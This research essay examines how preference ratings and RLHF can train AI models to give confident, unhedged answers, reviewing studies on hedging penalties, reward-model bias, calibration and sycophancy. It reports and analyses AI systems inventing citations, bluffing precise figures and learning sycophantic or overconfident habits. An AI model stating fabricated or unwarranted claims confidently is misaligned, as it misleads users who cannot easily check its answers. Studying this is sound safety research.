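Review by colleagues and clients doesn't always catch fabrications in important work. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* recounts how Deloitte apologized in 2025 for AI-generated errors in a report that had cost the Australian government A$440,000. The report, on a computer system for penalizing welfare recipients, cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The government had already published it when Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited one of his colleagues with a book he had never heard of.

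A made-up reference is among the easiest AI fabrications to check, because a library catalog will usually show within a minute whether the work exists. The case is therefore better evidence of whether people checked than of how hard the fabrication was to detect. One notorious case doesn't show how often this happens. In a survey of 2,500 employees and IT leaders for the software company GoTo, reported by IT-Online, nearly one in four of the IT leaders said that AI mistakes had already affected customers, clients or the bottom line, a figure that reflects only the mistakes they knew about.

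Rudge took no part in the conversation in which the AI produced the references, and so could not rate its response. If a consultant had clicked thumbs up when the reference list appeared, that approval would have stayed in the record after the scandal.

Employees also have a reason to hide that they used AI. In experiments published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026, Meyers, Bigman and colleagues found that managers trusted a report less when they knew AI had been used for it. The same year, the software company Atlassian showed 961 US knowledge workers the same email from an imaginary colleague, with or without a note about AI, and concluded that honesty about AI use backfires. Telling readers that AI had served the team reduced the stigma but didn't remove it.

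Lower trust may be a sensible response if it prompts the manager to check the references. But it also gives the analyst a reason to leave the note out, and more than half of the employees in the Melbourne survey said they had presented AI-generated content as their own. If she leaves it out, her manager judges the €2.4 billion figure as her work and decides how carefully to check it based on his opinion of her. If he discovers months later that the figure is wrong, he will complain to her. The developer learns of the error only if she goes back to the old conversation and clicks thumbs down, and by then she has little reason to.

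## Whether raters prefer confident answers to accurate ones

The calculation about dislikes assumed that users dislike a quarter of hedged answers, but that number was invented. Researchers have looked for a real penalty for hedging in preference data and found a small one. It's harder to say whether raters prefer confidence to accuracy.

### The penalty for hedging

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, investigated why language models so rarely express doubt. They searched four collections of preference data for phrases that signal uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", or certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". Two of the collections came from OpenAI, one came from Anthropic, and the fourth was synthetic.

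| Wording | Share of preferred texts with it | Share of rejected texts with it | How often a text with it won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47% |
| Phrase of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48% |

The last column follows from the other two, because each comparison has one preferred and one rejected text. Raters preferred the hedged text slightly less than half the time. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with phrases of certainty. They also preferred plain texts to texts with phrases of certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt, not in favor of emphatic certainty.

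However, raters may have penalized hedged answers because more of them were wrong. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers with phrases of certainty were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. Suppose a rater who always knows the truth compares one answer of each kind, and picks at random when both are right or both are wrong. If the two answers are right or wrong independently, she'll choose the certain one about 60% of the time. That 60–40 split is wider than the one in the preference data, even though she cares only about accuracy. The texts in the preference data were different, so this doesn't show that accuracy accounts for the penalty there. But we can't tell by counting hedges whether raters dislike doubt or wrong answers.

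### Errors in an assertive tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) came closer to testing this by varying the tone of the answers. They gave several models hidden instructions to answer either assertively, as if very knowledgeable, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Paid online workers then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers also marked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rate.

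| Instructed tone | Answers in which workers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers did | Workers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The assertive answers contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, but workers reported errors in them less than a third as often. This is the best evidence here that tone can hide mistakes. The last column is only a rough guide to how many errors the workers caught, since it compares two rates rather than tracking individual errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their own ratings may be biased.

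The earlier calculation assumed that users catch 20% of confident errors, however they are worded. If Hosking and colleagues are right, assertive wording lowers that figure, so users complain least often about the errors a developer most wants to hear about.

Other workers rated the same answers for overall quality, and their scores correlated strongly with how assertive the answers seemed (*r* = 0.68). Good answers may sound assertive because they are good, so the correlation doesn't show that workers rewarded the tone.

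Hosking and colleagues also examined how much different errors lowered quality scores in a separate set of 900 texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. If raters treat "I don't know" like a refusal, they would penalize abstention more than factual errors. The instruction to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the table excludes those refusals.

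### Accuracy counts for more

Raters do reward truth when they can recognize it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data. They were studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. GPT-4 judged which answer in each pair was more truthful, more assertive, closer to the user's beliefs and so on, for 23 features. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature mattered:

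P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)

Here φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. The weight α is the size of the feature's effect, and σ turns the total into the probability that raters prefer A. With everything else equal, a single feature raised that probability from 50% to at most about 56%. If truthfulness and assertiveness both had effects of that size, an answer that was more assertive but less truthful would win half the time.

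Sharma and colleagues found that raters favored truthful answers as well as ones that matched the user's beliefs. In some versions of the analysis, assertiveness predicted raters' choices better than matching beliefs did. Zhou and colleagues also used Anthropic's data, so this finding doesn't independently confirm theirs.

All three studies cover models that are now several generations old. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, analyzed newer data from three sources. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. MultiPref has ratings by both experts and non-experts, and PRISM covers controversial and value-laden topics. An AI model judged which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, and Findeis and colleagues measured how well that matched people's choices. Their agreement statistic, κ, converts to a winning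 percentage as (1 + κ) / 2:

| How often people chose the answer that… | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| was more factually correct | 67.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| made more confident statements | 61.5% | 64.5% | 61% |
| was longer | 58% | 67.5% | 63.5% |
| admitted limits or uncertainty more | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Each percentage covers only pairs in which the answers differed on that trait. People favored confidence in all three datasets, but they favored accuracy more. Only Arena shows a clear penalty for admitting uncertainty, so Zhou and colleagues' main finding replicates in one of the three.

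The table doesn't show what people do when the confident answer is wrong. Confident answers may often have been correct, and an AI judge decided which ones were. Findeis and colleagues claim only a correlation. The Arena comparisons date from the summer of 2024, so even this evidence predates the models people use today.

Two recent papers on sycophancy, neither of which tested confidence, give another reason not to blame raters too quickly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the Arena and Anthropic data along with a third collection. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but the difference was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Raters might likewise reward confidence mostly where it is justified. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared preference data with the example answers that developers train a model to imitate,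 and the preference data was not consistently more sycophantic.

### What users do with a hedge

Hedges can help users, which is a reason for raters not to mark them down. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of hedges in *I'm Not Sure, But*, a preregistered experiment with 404 people. When the AI expressed uncertainty, people overrelied on it less often and answered medical questions more accurately. First-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but…", was especially helpful.

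Phrases like "I am not sure" lowered people's ratings of human advisers in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments. If people rate assistants the same way, the wording that protects users best could also lower an answer's rating the most. Testing this would require collecting both ratings and decisions for the same answers.

Zhou and colleagues studied how people learn when to rely on an AI's hedged answers. Participants played 50 rounds of a quiz on obscure capital cities with an AI agent. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero if they chose to look the answer up. They saw their result after each round. In one version, the agent's confident answers were always right and its hedged answers were always wrong. After about 20 rounds, participants relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones.

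In other versions, five of the first 20 answers had misleading wording. The table shows the share of good decisions.

| Marvin's early mistakes | During the misleading rounds | In later rounds with reliable wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedged answers that were correct | 66% | 98% |
| Confident answers that were wrong | 76% | 86% |

In one experiment, people recovered completely from too much hedging but not from too much confidence. In the first 20 rounds of the overconfident version, they relied on 81% of the confident answers when 66% were correct. Each version had only 25 participants, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) study this kind of gap between models' accuracy and people's estimates of it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) covers five languages and reports that the problem isn't confined to English.

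Marvin's hedges in the reliable version were unrealistically accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared hedges placed on every wrong answer and no correct ones with hedges based on a model's own uncertainty. The perfectly placed hedges reduced people's acceptance of wrong answers from 59% to 34% and left their acceptance of correct answers about the same. Only 69% of the model's own hedges were on wrong answers. Those hedges reduced acceptance of the correct answers they were attached to from 87% to 49%. They reduced acceptance of the wrong answers they were attached to only from 57% to 41%, and that drop was not statistically significant.

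A rater who marks down hedges may have a good reason, because users will throw away correct answers if an assistant hedges on them. Penalizing a hedge is useful only when the hedge is misplaced, and a rater can't judge that without knowing whether the answer was right.

### A preference or a quick guess

Many raters may have no settled opinion about hedges. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, partly to be cooperative and partly to avoid seeming ignorant. A rater who must choose between two figures for the Polish warehousing market without knowing which is right is in much the same position as the analyst in her meeting.

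Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had rated the same or very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, where people judge how harmful a prompt is, the ratings differed by that much in 36% of 673 cases. One person gave the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scores of 10, 50 and 100.

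One person gave the same neutral answer to the question of whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of both 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could look either balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind at that moment. A range such as "between one and four billion" could also look balanced or evasive.

If raters chose at random, hedged answers would win half of their comparisons with confident ones. A consistent penalty for hedging, however small, needs another explanation, but it doesn't have to be a considered preference. If raters who can't tell which answer is right all rely on the same cue, such as tone, their guesses will lean in the same direction, and collecting more ratings won't cancel that out. Ghafouri and colleagues found a lean of this sort in PluriHarms, where the less consistent raters judged prompts to be 13 points less harmful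 on average. They didn't test hedges or confidence, so applying their work here takes some inference.

We could test why raters prefer confident answers by telling them the truth and seeing whether they change their choice. Suppose a rater prefers "€2.4 billion" to a range of one to four billion, then learns that published estimates span that range. If she switches to the range, she was using tone as a substitute for checking, but if she keeps the single figure, she prefers confidence even when it isn't warranted.

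Sharma and colleagues ran a partial version of this test. They showed online workers, who had no internet access, a persuasive answer that agreed with a common misconception and another that corrected it. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They seem to have cared about the truth but had trouble identifying it. The test was hard because the researchers had picked each false answer from 4,096 attempts for how well it scored. However, the study compared persuasive arguments and didn't test whether workers preferred unhedged answers to hedged ones.

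### Expertise, time and stakes

If tone stands in for checking, anything that makes checking easier should shrink the bias. Consider a rater who sees a confident wrong answer next to a hedged correct one. She checks a share *v* of such pairs and then always picks the correct answer. Otherwise she picks the confident one with probability *c*. The confident error wins

(1 − *v*) × *c*

of the time, so it stops winning most comparisons once *v* exceeds 1 − 0.5/*c*.

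| Chance of picking the confident answer without checking | Share of pairs she must check before the correct answer usually wins |
| --- | --- |
| 55% | More than 9% |
| 62% | More than 19% |
| 75% | More than 33% |
| 90% | More than 44% |

The 62% is close to the figure for confident statements in Arena, though the Arena figure includes pairs in which the confident answer was the better one. With a bias of that size, checking one pair in five would be enough. This is encouraging because it suggests that developers don't need raters who are immune to tone. It is less encouraging if checks often miss the error, which Hosking and colleagues' results suggest happens most with assertive answers.

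Their workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. More time would probably have helped, although none of these studies varied how long workers had.

Experts can recognize some errors without looking anything up. In the MultiPref dataset, Findeis and colleagues found that experts had the same preferences as non-experts, but less strongly. For instance, experts' preference for longer answers measured 0.30 to 0.32, compared with 0.37 for non-experts. If the same is true of confidence, expertise reduces raters' bias toward it but doesn't remove it.

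None of the studies described here had professionals compare hedged and unhedged answers about their own work, which is a large gap given how much developers rely on specialist raters. A tax adviser would catch an invented rule more easily than an online worker would. She would also be more annoyed by "this may be deductible" when she knows that it is, and in that case her dislike of the hedge would be good feedback. In a related example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), most human evaluators preferred an answer with specific technical details to a vague overview. A rater in a hurry may confuse honest doubt with vagueness.

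Experience alone may not be enough for raters to recognize overconfidence. Even the HR consultants in Ronay and colleagues' field study often misjudged who was overconfident. Marvin's partners learned to use hedges well within 20 rounds, probably because they found out the truth after each one. Paid raters, by contrast, seldom find out which market figure was right, however many they have judged.

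Higher stakes could make raters prefer either accuracy or confidence. An employee who has to defend a figure to the board has more reason to check it than someone paid £0.60. But she also needs a single figure for her slide, so she may prefer a precise answer to a range such as "between one and four billion". I expect higher stakes to improve accuracy mainly when the rater will face the consequences of a mistake.

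### Certainty that nobody stated

Tenney and colleagues found that listeners punish a boast in words once they know it was false, but largely forgive a confident manner. An assistant's text has no posture or voice, but Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that it can still convey confidence without explicitly claiming it. In one of their experiments, people saw only the opening of an answer and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is…" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on explicit claims of certainty.

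When an assistant states "€2.4 billion" without qualification, it therefore makes a claim that anyone can disprove, but readers infer the certainty from its manner, as they did with the analyst. A general notice that the assistant can make mistakes then works like the analyst's excuse that she had only given a ballpark figure.

Expressing certainty seems to give an answer no advantage over stating it plainly, since people rely on both equally and raters slightly prefer the plain version. It may also do more harm later. After Marvin's confident mistakes, people made worse use of his answers for the rest of the game and even began to misread his hedges. Zhou and colleagues didn't test early mistakes that were stated plainly, so we don't know whether people would have forgiven those more easily.

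The difference between the two kinds of confidence hardly matters for most ratings, because people give them before they know whether the answer is correct. At that stage, both kinds benefited the speaker about equally in Tenney and colleagues' experiments. Raters can penalize either kind only after someone has checked the answer.

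## How a bias in ratings becomes a habit of the model

Raters lean toward confident answers only slightly in most of the data, and an assistant that leaned just as slightly would hardly be a problem. But training can change the size of a preference. Under standard assumptions, raters who choose flat answers 55% of the time can produce an assistant that gives flat answers 88% of the time. ("Flat" here means stated without a hedge, like "€2.4 billion".)

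### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B)

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the difference between them into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding 3 to every score doesn't change it.

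Training fits the reward model's scores to the raters' choices. If raters prefer unhedged answers to hedged ones 55 times out of 100, the unhedged answers must score higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

That gap could arise in several ways. Every rater might lean slightly toward flat answers. Or 10% of raters might always choose them while the other 90% choose at random, which also gives 55%. Or the flat answers might have been better a little more often. The reward model receives the same 0.20 in all three cases.

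### From a score to a habit

If the developer trained the assistant only to score as highly as possible, it would drift toward whatever text the reward model overrates. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number called β sets its strength. The best the assistant can then do is

π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

where π_ref(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, and π(*y*) is the probability after training. Suppose the starting model gives flat answers half the time and β is 0.1. The gap of 0.20 becomes 0.20/0.1 = 2.0 in the exponent, so training multiplies the odds of a flat answer by about 7.4. Odds of 7.4 to 1 are 88%.

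This is the same as multiplying the odds by 55/45 ten times over. With β = 1 the assistant would match its raters exactly, and with a smaller β it exaggerates them:

| How often raters choose the flat answer | Flat answers after training, β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 53% | 53% | 65% | 77% | 92% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
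| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% | over 99% |

The result also depends on how often the model gave flat answers before training. If it gave them only 1% of the time, the same training would raise that to 7%. If it never gave them, training of this idealized kind couldn't introduce them.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses these two formulas to work out when training makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one here.) Light training increases agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average, but the effect of heavy training depends more on the few highest-scoring answers, so it can go in the opposite direction.

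The same thing could happen with market figures. Suppose half of the starting model's answers are hedges, 40% are plausible flat figures and 10% are absurd ones, such as €2.4 trillion. Raters choose a plausible figure over a hedge 60% of the time, but an absurd one only 1% of the time. Overall, flat answers then win 48% of their comparisons with hedges, and their average score is lower than that of hedges. Very light training (β = 10) would reduce the share of flat answers from 50% to 49%. Much stronger training (β = 0.1) would raise it to 98%, and almost all of those answers would be plausible, so raters who catch only absurd errors can teach an assistant to make believable ones.

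Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. This matched the direction the theory predicted, but the reward models scored corrections higher on most questions. The experiment varied whether answers agreed with the user, and nobody has yet repeated it with hedged and unhedged answers.

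They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because that person may share a mistake in the prompt. When an office collects ratings through thumbs buttons, the employee who wrote the prompt also rates the answer.

Training also amplifies raters' preference for accuracy, which the data in the last section suggest is stronger. But an assistant can drop a hedge on any question, even when it can't produce the right figure. To reward accuracy, the reward model also has to identify the right figure, which is much harder than detecting the word "probably".

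These calculations assume unlimited ratings, a reward model that fits them perfectly, and training that reaches the exact optimum. They also assume that flat and hedged answers are otherwise equally good. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training only approximates these conditions. The 88% therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast for any particular assistant.

### When a made-up answer pays

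The 55% was an assumption in that example. Whether raters' scores favor flat answers depends on how often the raters check them.

Let an accepted flat answer score 1, a flat answer that a rater catches as wrong score −*c*, and a hedge score *h*. If flat answers are right with probability *p* and raters check a share *v* of them, raters catch an error with probability (1 − *p*) · *v*. The average score of a flat answer is then

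1 − (1 − *p*) · *v* · (1 + *c*)

and it beats the hedge when

(1 − *p*) · *v* · (1 + *c*) < 1 − *h*

If the assistant's best guess on a question is right half the time, and *c* = 1 and *h* = 0.6, the left side is *v* and the right side is 0.4. The flat answer therefore gets a higher rating on average whenever raters check fewer than 40% of answers.

| Chance that the flat answer is right | Share raters must check before the hedge wins (*c* = 1, *h* = 0.6) | The same share if *h* = 0.8, or if *c* = 3 |
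| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | More than 20% | More than 10% |
| 25% | More than 27% | More than 13% |
| 50% | More than 40% | More than 20% |
| 75% | More than 80% | More than 40% |
| 85% | Not even 100% is enough | More than 67% |

As with the analyst's bluffs, checking deters pure inventions more easily than decent guesses.

Two different changes give the same value in the last column. Raising the score of a hedge from 0.6 to 0.8 halves the checking that raters need to do, and so does raising *c* from 1 to 3, which doubles the total loss from a caught error. Scoring hedges higher may be easier to arrange, since it doesn't require anyone to catch errors, but it also rewards useless hedges.

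If a reward model learns these average scores and the developer again trains with β = 0.1, small changes in how often raters check answers have large effects. For the 50% guess, an assistant that began with equal shares would give flat answers 27% of the time if raters checked half of the answers, 73% if they checked 30%, and 95% if they checked 10%. Rough calculations from the survey of AI users put the verification rate between 39% and 60%, so we can't tell which side of the threshold a typical office is on.

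The threshold leaves out several things:

- Raters miss errors even when they check. If they find 80% of them, they have to check more than 50% of answers, instead of 40%.
- Raters don't check at random, and a confident tone may make them check less.
- Hedges don't all get the same score.
- The assistant may have some information about how likely it is to be right. It could then learn to hedge on its worst guesses and answer the others flatly.

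The last of these is encouraging because it means training needn't produce the same tone everywhere. With *c* = 1 and *h* = 0.6, an assistant whose raters check every answer scores best by answering without hedging only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. If they check 30% of answers, the threshold drops to 33%. Tests that count only right answers also reward such guessing, so raters aren't its only possible cause.

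### Stated confidence and the reward model

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested real reward models for a bias toward confidence. They took pairs of answers from a standard reward-model test, in which one answer is known to be better, and added a random confidence score to each answer, such as "Confidence: 9". High scores ranged from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3.

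When two copies of an answer differed only in that number, the reward models consistently gave the copy with the higher number a better score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the good answer had a low number and the bad answer had a high one, the reward models scored the bad answer above the good one much more often than they had without the numbers.

Leng and colleagues had added these numbers at random, and preference data rarely contain such scores, so the reward models must have generalized from something else. That could be raters' preference for confident wording. But a "9" may also score well because it looks like a good grade, and the experiment didn't trace the bias to any rater.

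The assistants showed a matching pattern. Leng and colleagues had two assistants trained on preferences, and the versions from just before that training, answer common-sense questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The earlier versions used a fairly wide range of scores, while the later ones mostly gave scores near the top.

### Repairing the reward

The crudest fix is to deduct a fixed amount from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest deduction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the simple example with flat answers, the equivalent would be to deduct 0.20 for every flat answer, which brings their share back from 88% to 50%. But this would also penalize the assistant for saying flatly that Warsaw is the capital of Poland.

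Leng and colleagues' two fixes instead make the reward for confidence depend on the quality of the answer. Both modify proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for the last stage of training.

For PPO-M, Leng and colleagues attached high and low confidence scores to both the preferred and the rejected answer in each pair, then trained the reward model further to reward high confidence in preferred answers and low confidence in rejected ones.

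PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and corrects its output. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores what is left, and calculates

*r* = *r̂* + 2 · (*r̂* − Δ) · (*s* − 0.5)

where *r̂* is the score without the confidence statement, Δ is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. With an average of 1.0, it works like this:

| Answer | Score without confidence | Reward if it states 90% | Reward if it states 10% |
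| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better than average | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Worse than average | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both repairs are inexpensive because they don't need anyone to supply the correct answers. Their main weakness is that they instead use the raters' preference, or the reward model's score, as a stand-in for truth. If raters liked "€2.4 billion" and never checked it, both methods would reward the assistant for being very sure of it.

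Leng and colleagues tested the methods on two small open models. The table shows the calibration error of one, Llama3-8B, when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, here in percentage points.

| Test | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions | 9.3 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
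| Common sense | 20.8 | 17.3 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 46.1 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 38.5 | 33.2 |
| Counting objects | 50.5 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| School math problems | 86.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 80.3 |

Both repairs beat ordinary PPO on all six tests without making the model noticeably worse at general conversation. But large errors remained on most tests. On the math problems, the model was right about one time in ten, yet its confidence in its answers was still near the maximum.

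Leng and colleagues' table only partly supports their claim that ordinary PPO worsens calibration. For one model, calibration error fell on four of the six tests, largely because the model got more answers right while its stated confidence was already close to the maximum. For the other model, Mistral-7B, the error rose on five of the six tests, but by less than two points each time.

A model's calibration error can also fall without the model getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On the common-sense questions, PPO-C reduced the error from 17.3 to 4.6 points, but the probability that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one stayed at 58%, where random guessing would give 50%. The model had mostly learned to state lower confidence whether it was right or wrong. That is still an improvement, but it wouldn't help an employee decide which answers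 to check.

Leng and colleagues did better on this with a third version, which applies the idea behind PPO-M to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the assistant on raters' comparisons without a separate reward model. On the science questions, the chance that a right answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 58% to 72% for Mistral-7B, although the model's calibration error rose by about a point.

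### Overconfidence without biased raters

If rewarding a model for pleasing people makes it overconfident, a strong reward of that kind should make it obviously so. Sahoo (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. The reward was +1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. The drift penalty was 0.1, as in the example above.

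Calibration didn't collapse, despite the paper's title. After 750 training steps, calibration error on 1,000 exam questions was 10.3 points, compared with 9.7 for the original model, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.38). Sahoo suggests that the training was too weak, since the original model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts.

Another possible reason is that Sahoo measured the probabilities the model assigned to the four options of a multiple-choice question, not how certain its wording was. A model could learn to bluff by writing "definitely" while those probabilities stayed the same, and this experiment would not have detected it.

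Training can also make a model overconfident even when the rewards are perfectly accurate. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 60 of 100 questions that the model can't tell apart. If the developer trains the model to imitate the correct answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, it learns to give "yes" a probability of 60%. If the developer instead rewards the model for each correct answer, it earns the most on average by always saying "yes", so the probability of "yes" climbs toward 100%, though that answer is right only 60% of the time.

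In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make this argument formally, then compare the methods by training copies of another small model, Qwen3-4B, on the same data from seven benchmarks. One copy learned by imitation, one by DPO and one by GRPO, a relative of PPO.

| Copy of the model | Calibration error | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one |
| --- | --- | --- |
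| Starting model | 16.3 | 81% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.4 | 88% |
| GRPO | 13.5 | 81% |
| DPO | 11.7 | 79% |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly did best. The models trained with GRPO and DPO ended with lower calibration error than the starting model, although the abstract says these methods "degraded confidence reliability". Only DPO made the model slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower error to better accuracy and say the underlying overconfidence remained. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the comparison is stronger evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair such a model than of what reinforcement learning does to a model that has not had it.

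*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) also found that training with rewards a program can verify improved performance but made models extremely overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning gave smaller gains and better calibration. But *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can also change calibration substantially, depending on how long it runs and how many examples it uses.

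*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that open models' probabilities became more concentrated at every stage of training. DPO widened the margin between a model's first choice and the alternatives, but the concentration had already begun during supervised fine-tuning. We therefore need to know how an assistant behaved before it was trained on ratings if we are to blame the raters.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open models before and after they were trained to act as assistants. The training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but raised calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points to that error. Because the training combines imitation with learning from preferences, the results don't show how much of the increase in calibration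 error came from ratings.

They also found that models were more confident in an answer when it was labeled as their own. They showed a model a question with an answer, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as a message from the user, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The average difference in confidence was 18 points when the models gave a percentage and 27 points when they chose from phrases such as "somewhat high".

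This is surprising if we expect assistants mainly to flatter users, because flattery would make the user's answer look better. It also suggests asking the assistant to judge its own answer as though the user had written it, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found improved calibration without retraining. But this only helps when someone asks for a confidence estimate, which the analyst's colleagues will rarely do.

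### How a mild preference for a phrase might spread

Researchers can also look for amplification in wording, which is easier to count than confidence. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) found that the phrase "rather than" appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in language technology papers in 2019 and 0.99 times in 2026. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, used the phrase in every paper the researchers asked it to write.

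In two collections of human ratings, answers containing the phrase had 1.37 and 1.24 times the odds of winning, after adjusting for length. The lower figure is about a 55 to 45 preference. With β = 0.1, the formula would turn that 1.24 into a more than eightfold increase in the model's odds of using the phrase.

That resembles what happened, but Zamaraeva and colleagues offer it only as a conjecture, and their most direct test went against it. They had an open model, Tülu 3 8B, write papers from 46 recent titles and abstracts at three stages of its training. The phrase appeared in 11 of the papers after supervised fine-tuning, 12 after preference training, and 13 from the final model. The ratings used for Tülu 3 came from another AI and favored the phrase less, with odds of 1.09, and the papers were short. Still, the preference in the data didn't visibly become a habit of the model. The models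 that use the phrase heavily are commercial, and nobody outside the companies can inspect their training data.

The same process could also make an assistant too cautious, and one that adds "I could be wrong" to every answer is no better calibrated than one that never does. In MultiPref, one of the datasets in the last section, people chose the answer that admitted more uncertainty 53% of the time. With β = 0.1, that preference would raise the share of answers admitting uncertainty from 50% to 77%, including answers that give no reason for it.

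### Promotion and training

A company that slightly favors confident people also applies a small bias, so we can compare the two processes. Suppose that at each level, the company promotes 22% of confident employees and 18% of equally able but modest ones. If half of the staff are confident at the start, confident people make up 55% of those promoted once, 65% of those promoted three times, and 88% of those promoted ten times.

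These numbers match those in the training example because each promotion multiplies the odds by 55/45, and training with β = 0.1 multiplies them by the same factor ten times. But few careers include ten promotions, and each one takes years, whereas Sahoo's training run took 750 steps on a single processor. So even if managers and raters had identical tastes, training could exaggerate those tastes much sooner.

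Training on ratings would also reward confident fabrication more evenly than an organization does. One head of department may love a precise figure while another distrusts it, so cautious employees can find a boss who appreciates them. A reward model combines everyone's ratings into a single standard and scores every answer by it. The resulting assistant then works in every department at once, while an overconfident manager mostly affects the people nearby, even though Cheng and colleagues found that overconfidence spreads between coworkers.

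Promotion and training differ in other ways. Promotion selects people but mostly leaves them unchanged, while training changes the assistant itself. Employees can also anticipate a promotion decision and adapt to it, by bluffing in front of one manager and keeping quiet in front of another. Most of the overconfidence in the promotion studies seems to have been sincere, whereas training on ratings could change an assistant's wording without changing its underlying probabilities, which would be more like teaching an honest employee to bluff.

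Poor results eventually counted against the overconfident MBAs in Reuben and colleagues' study, but a thumbs-up given to a model's answer stays in place unless someone revisits it.

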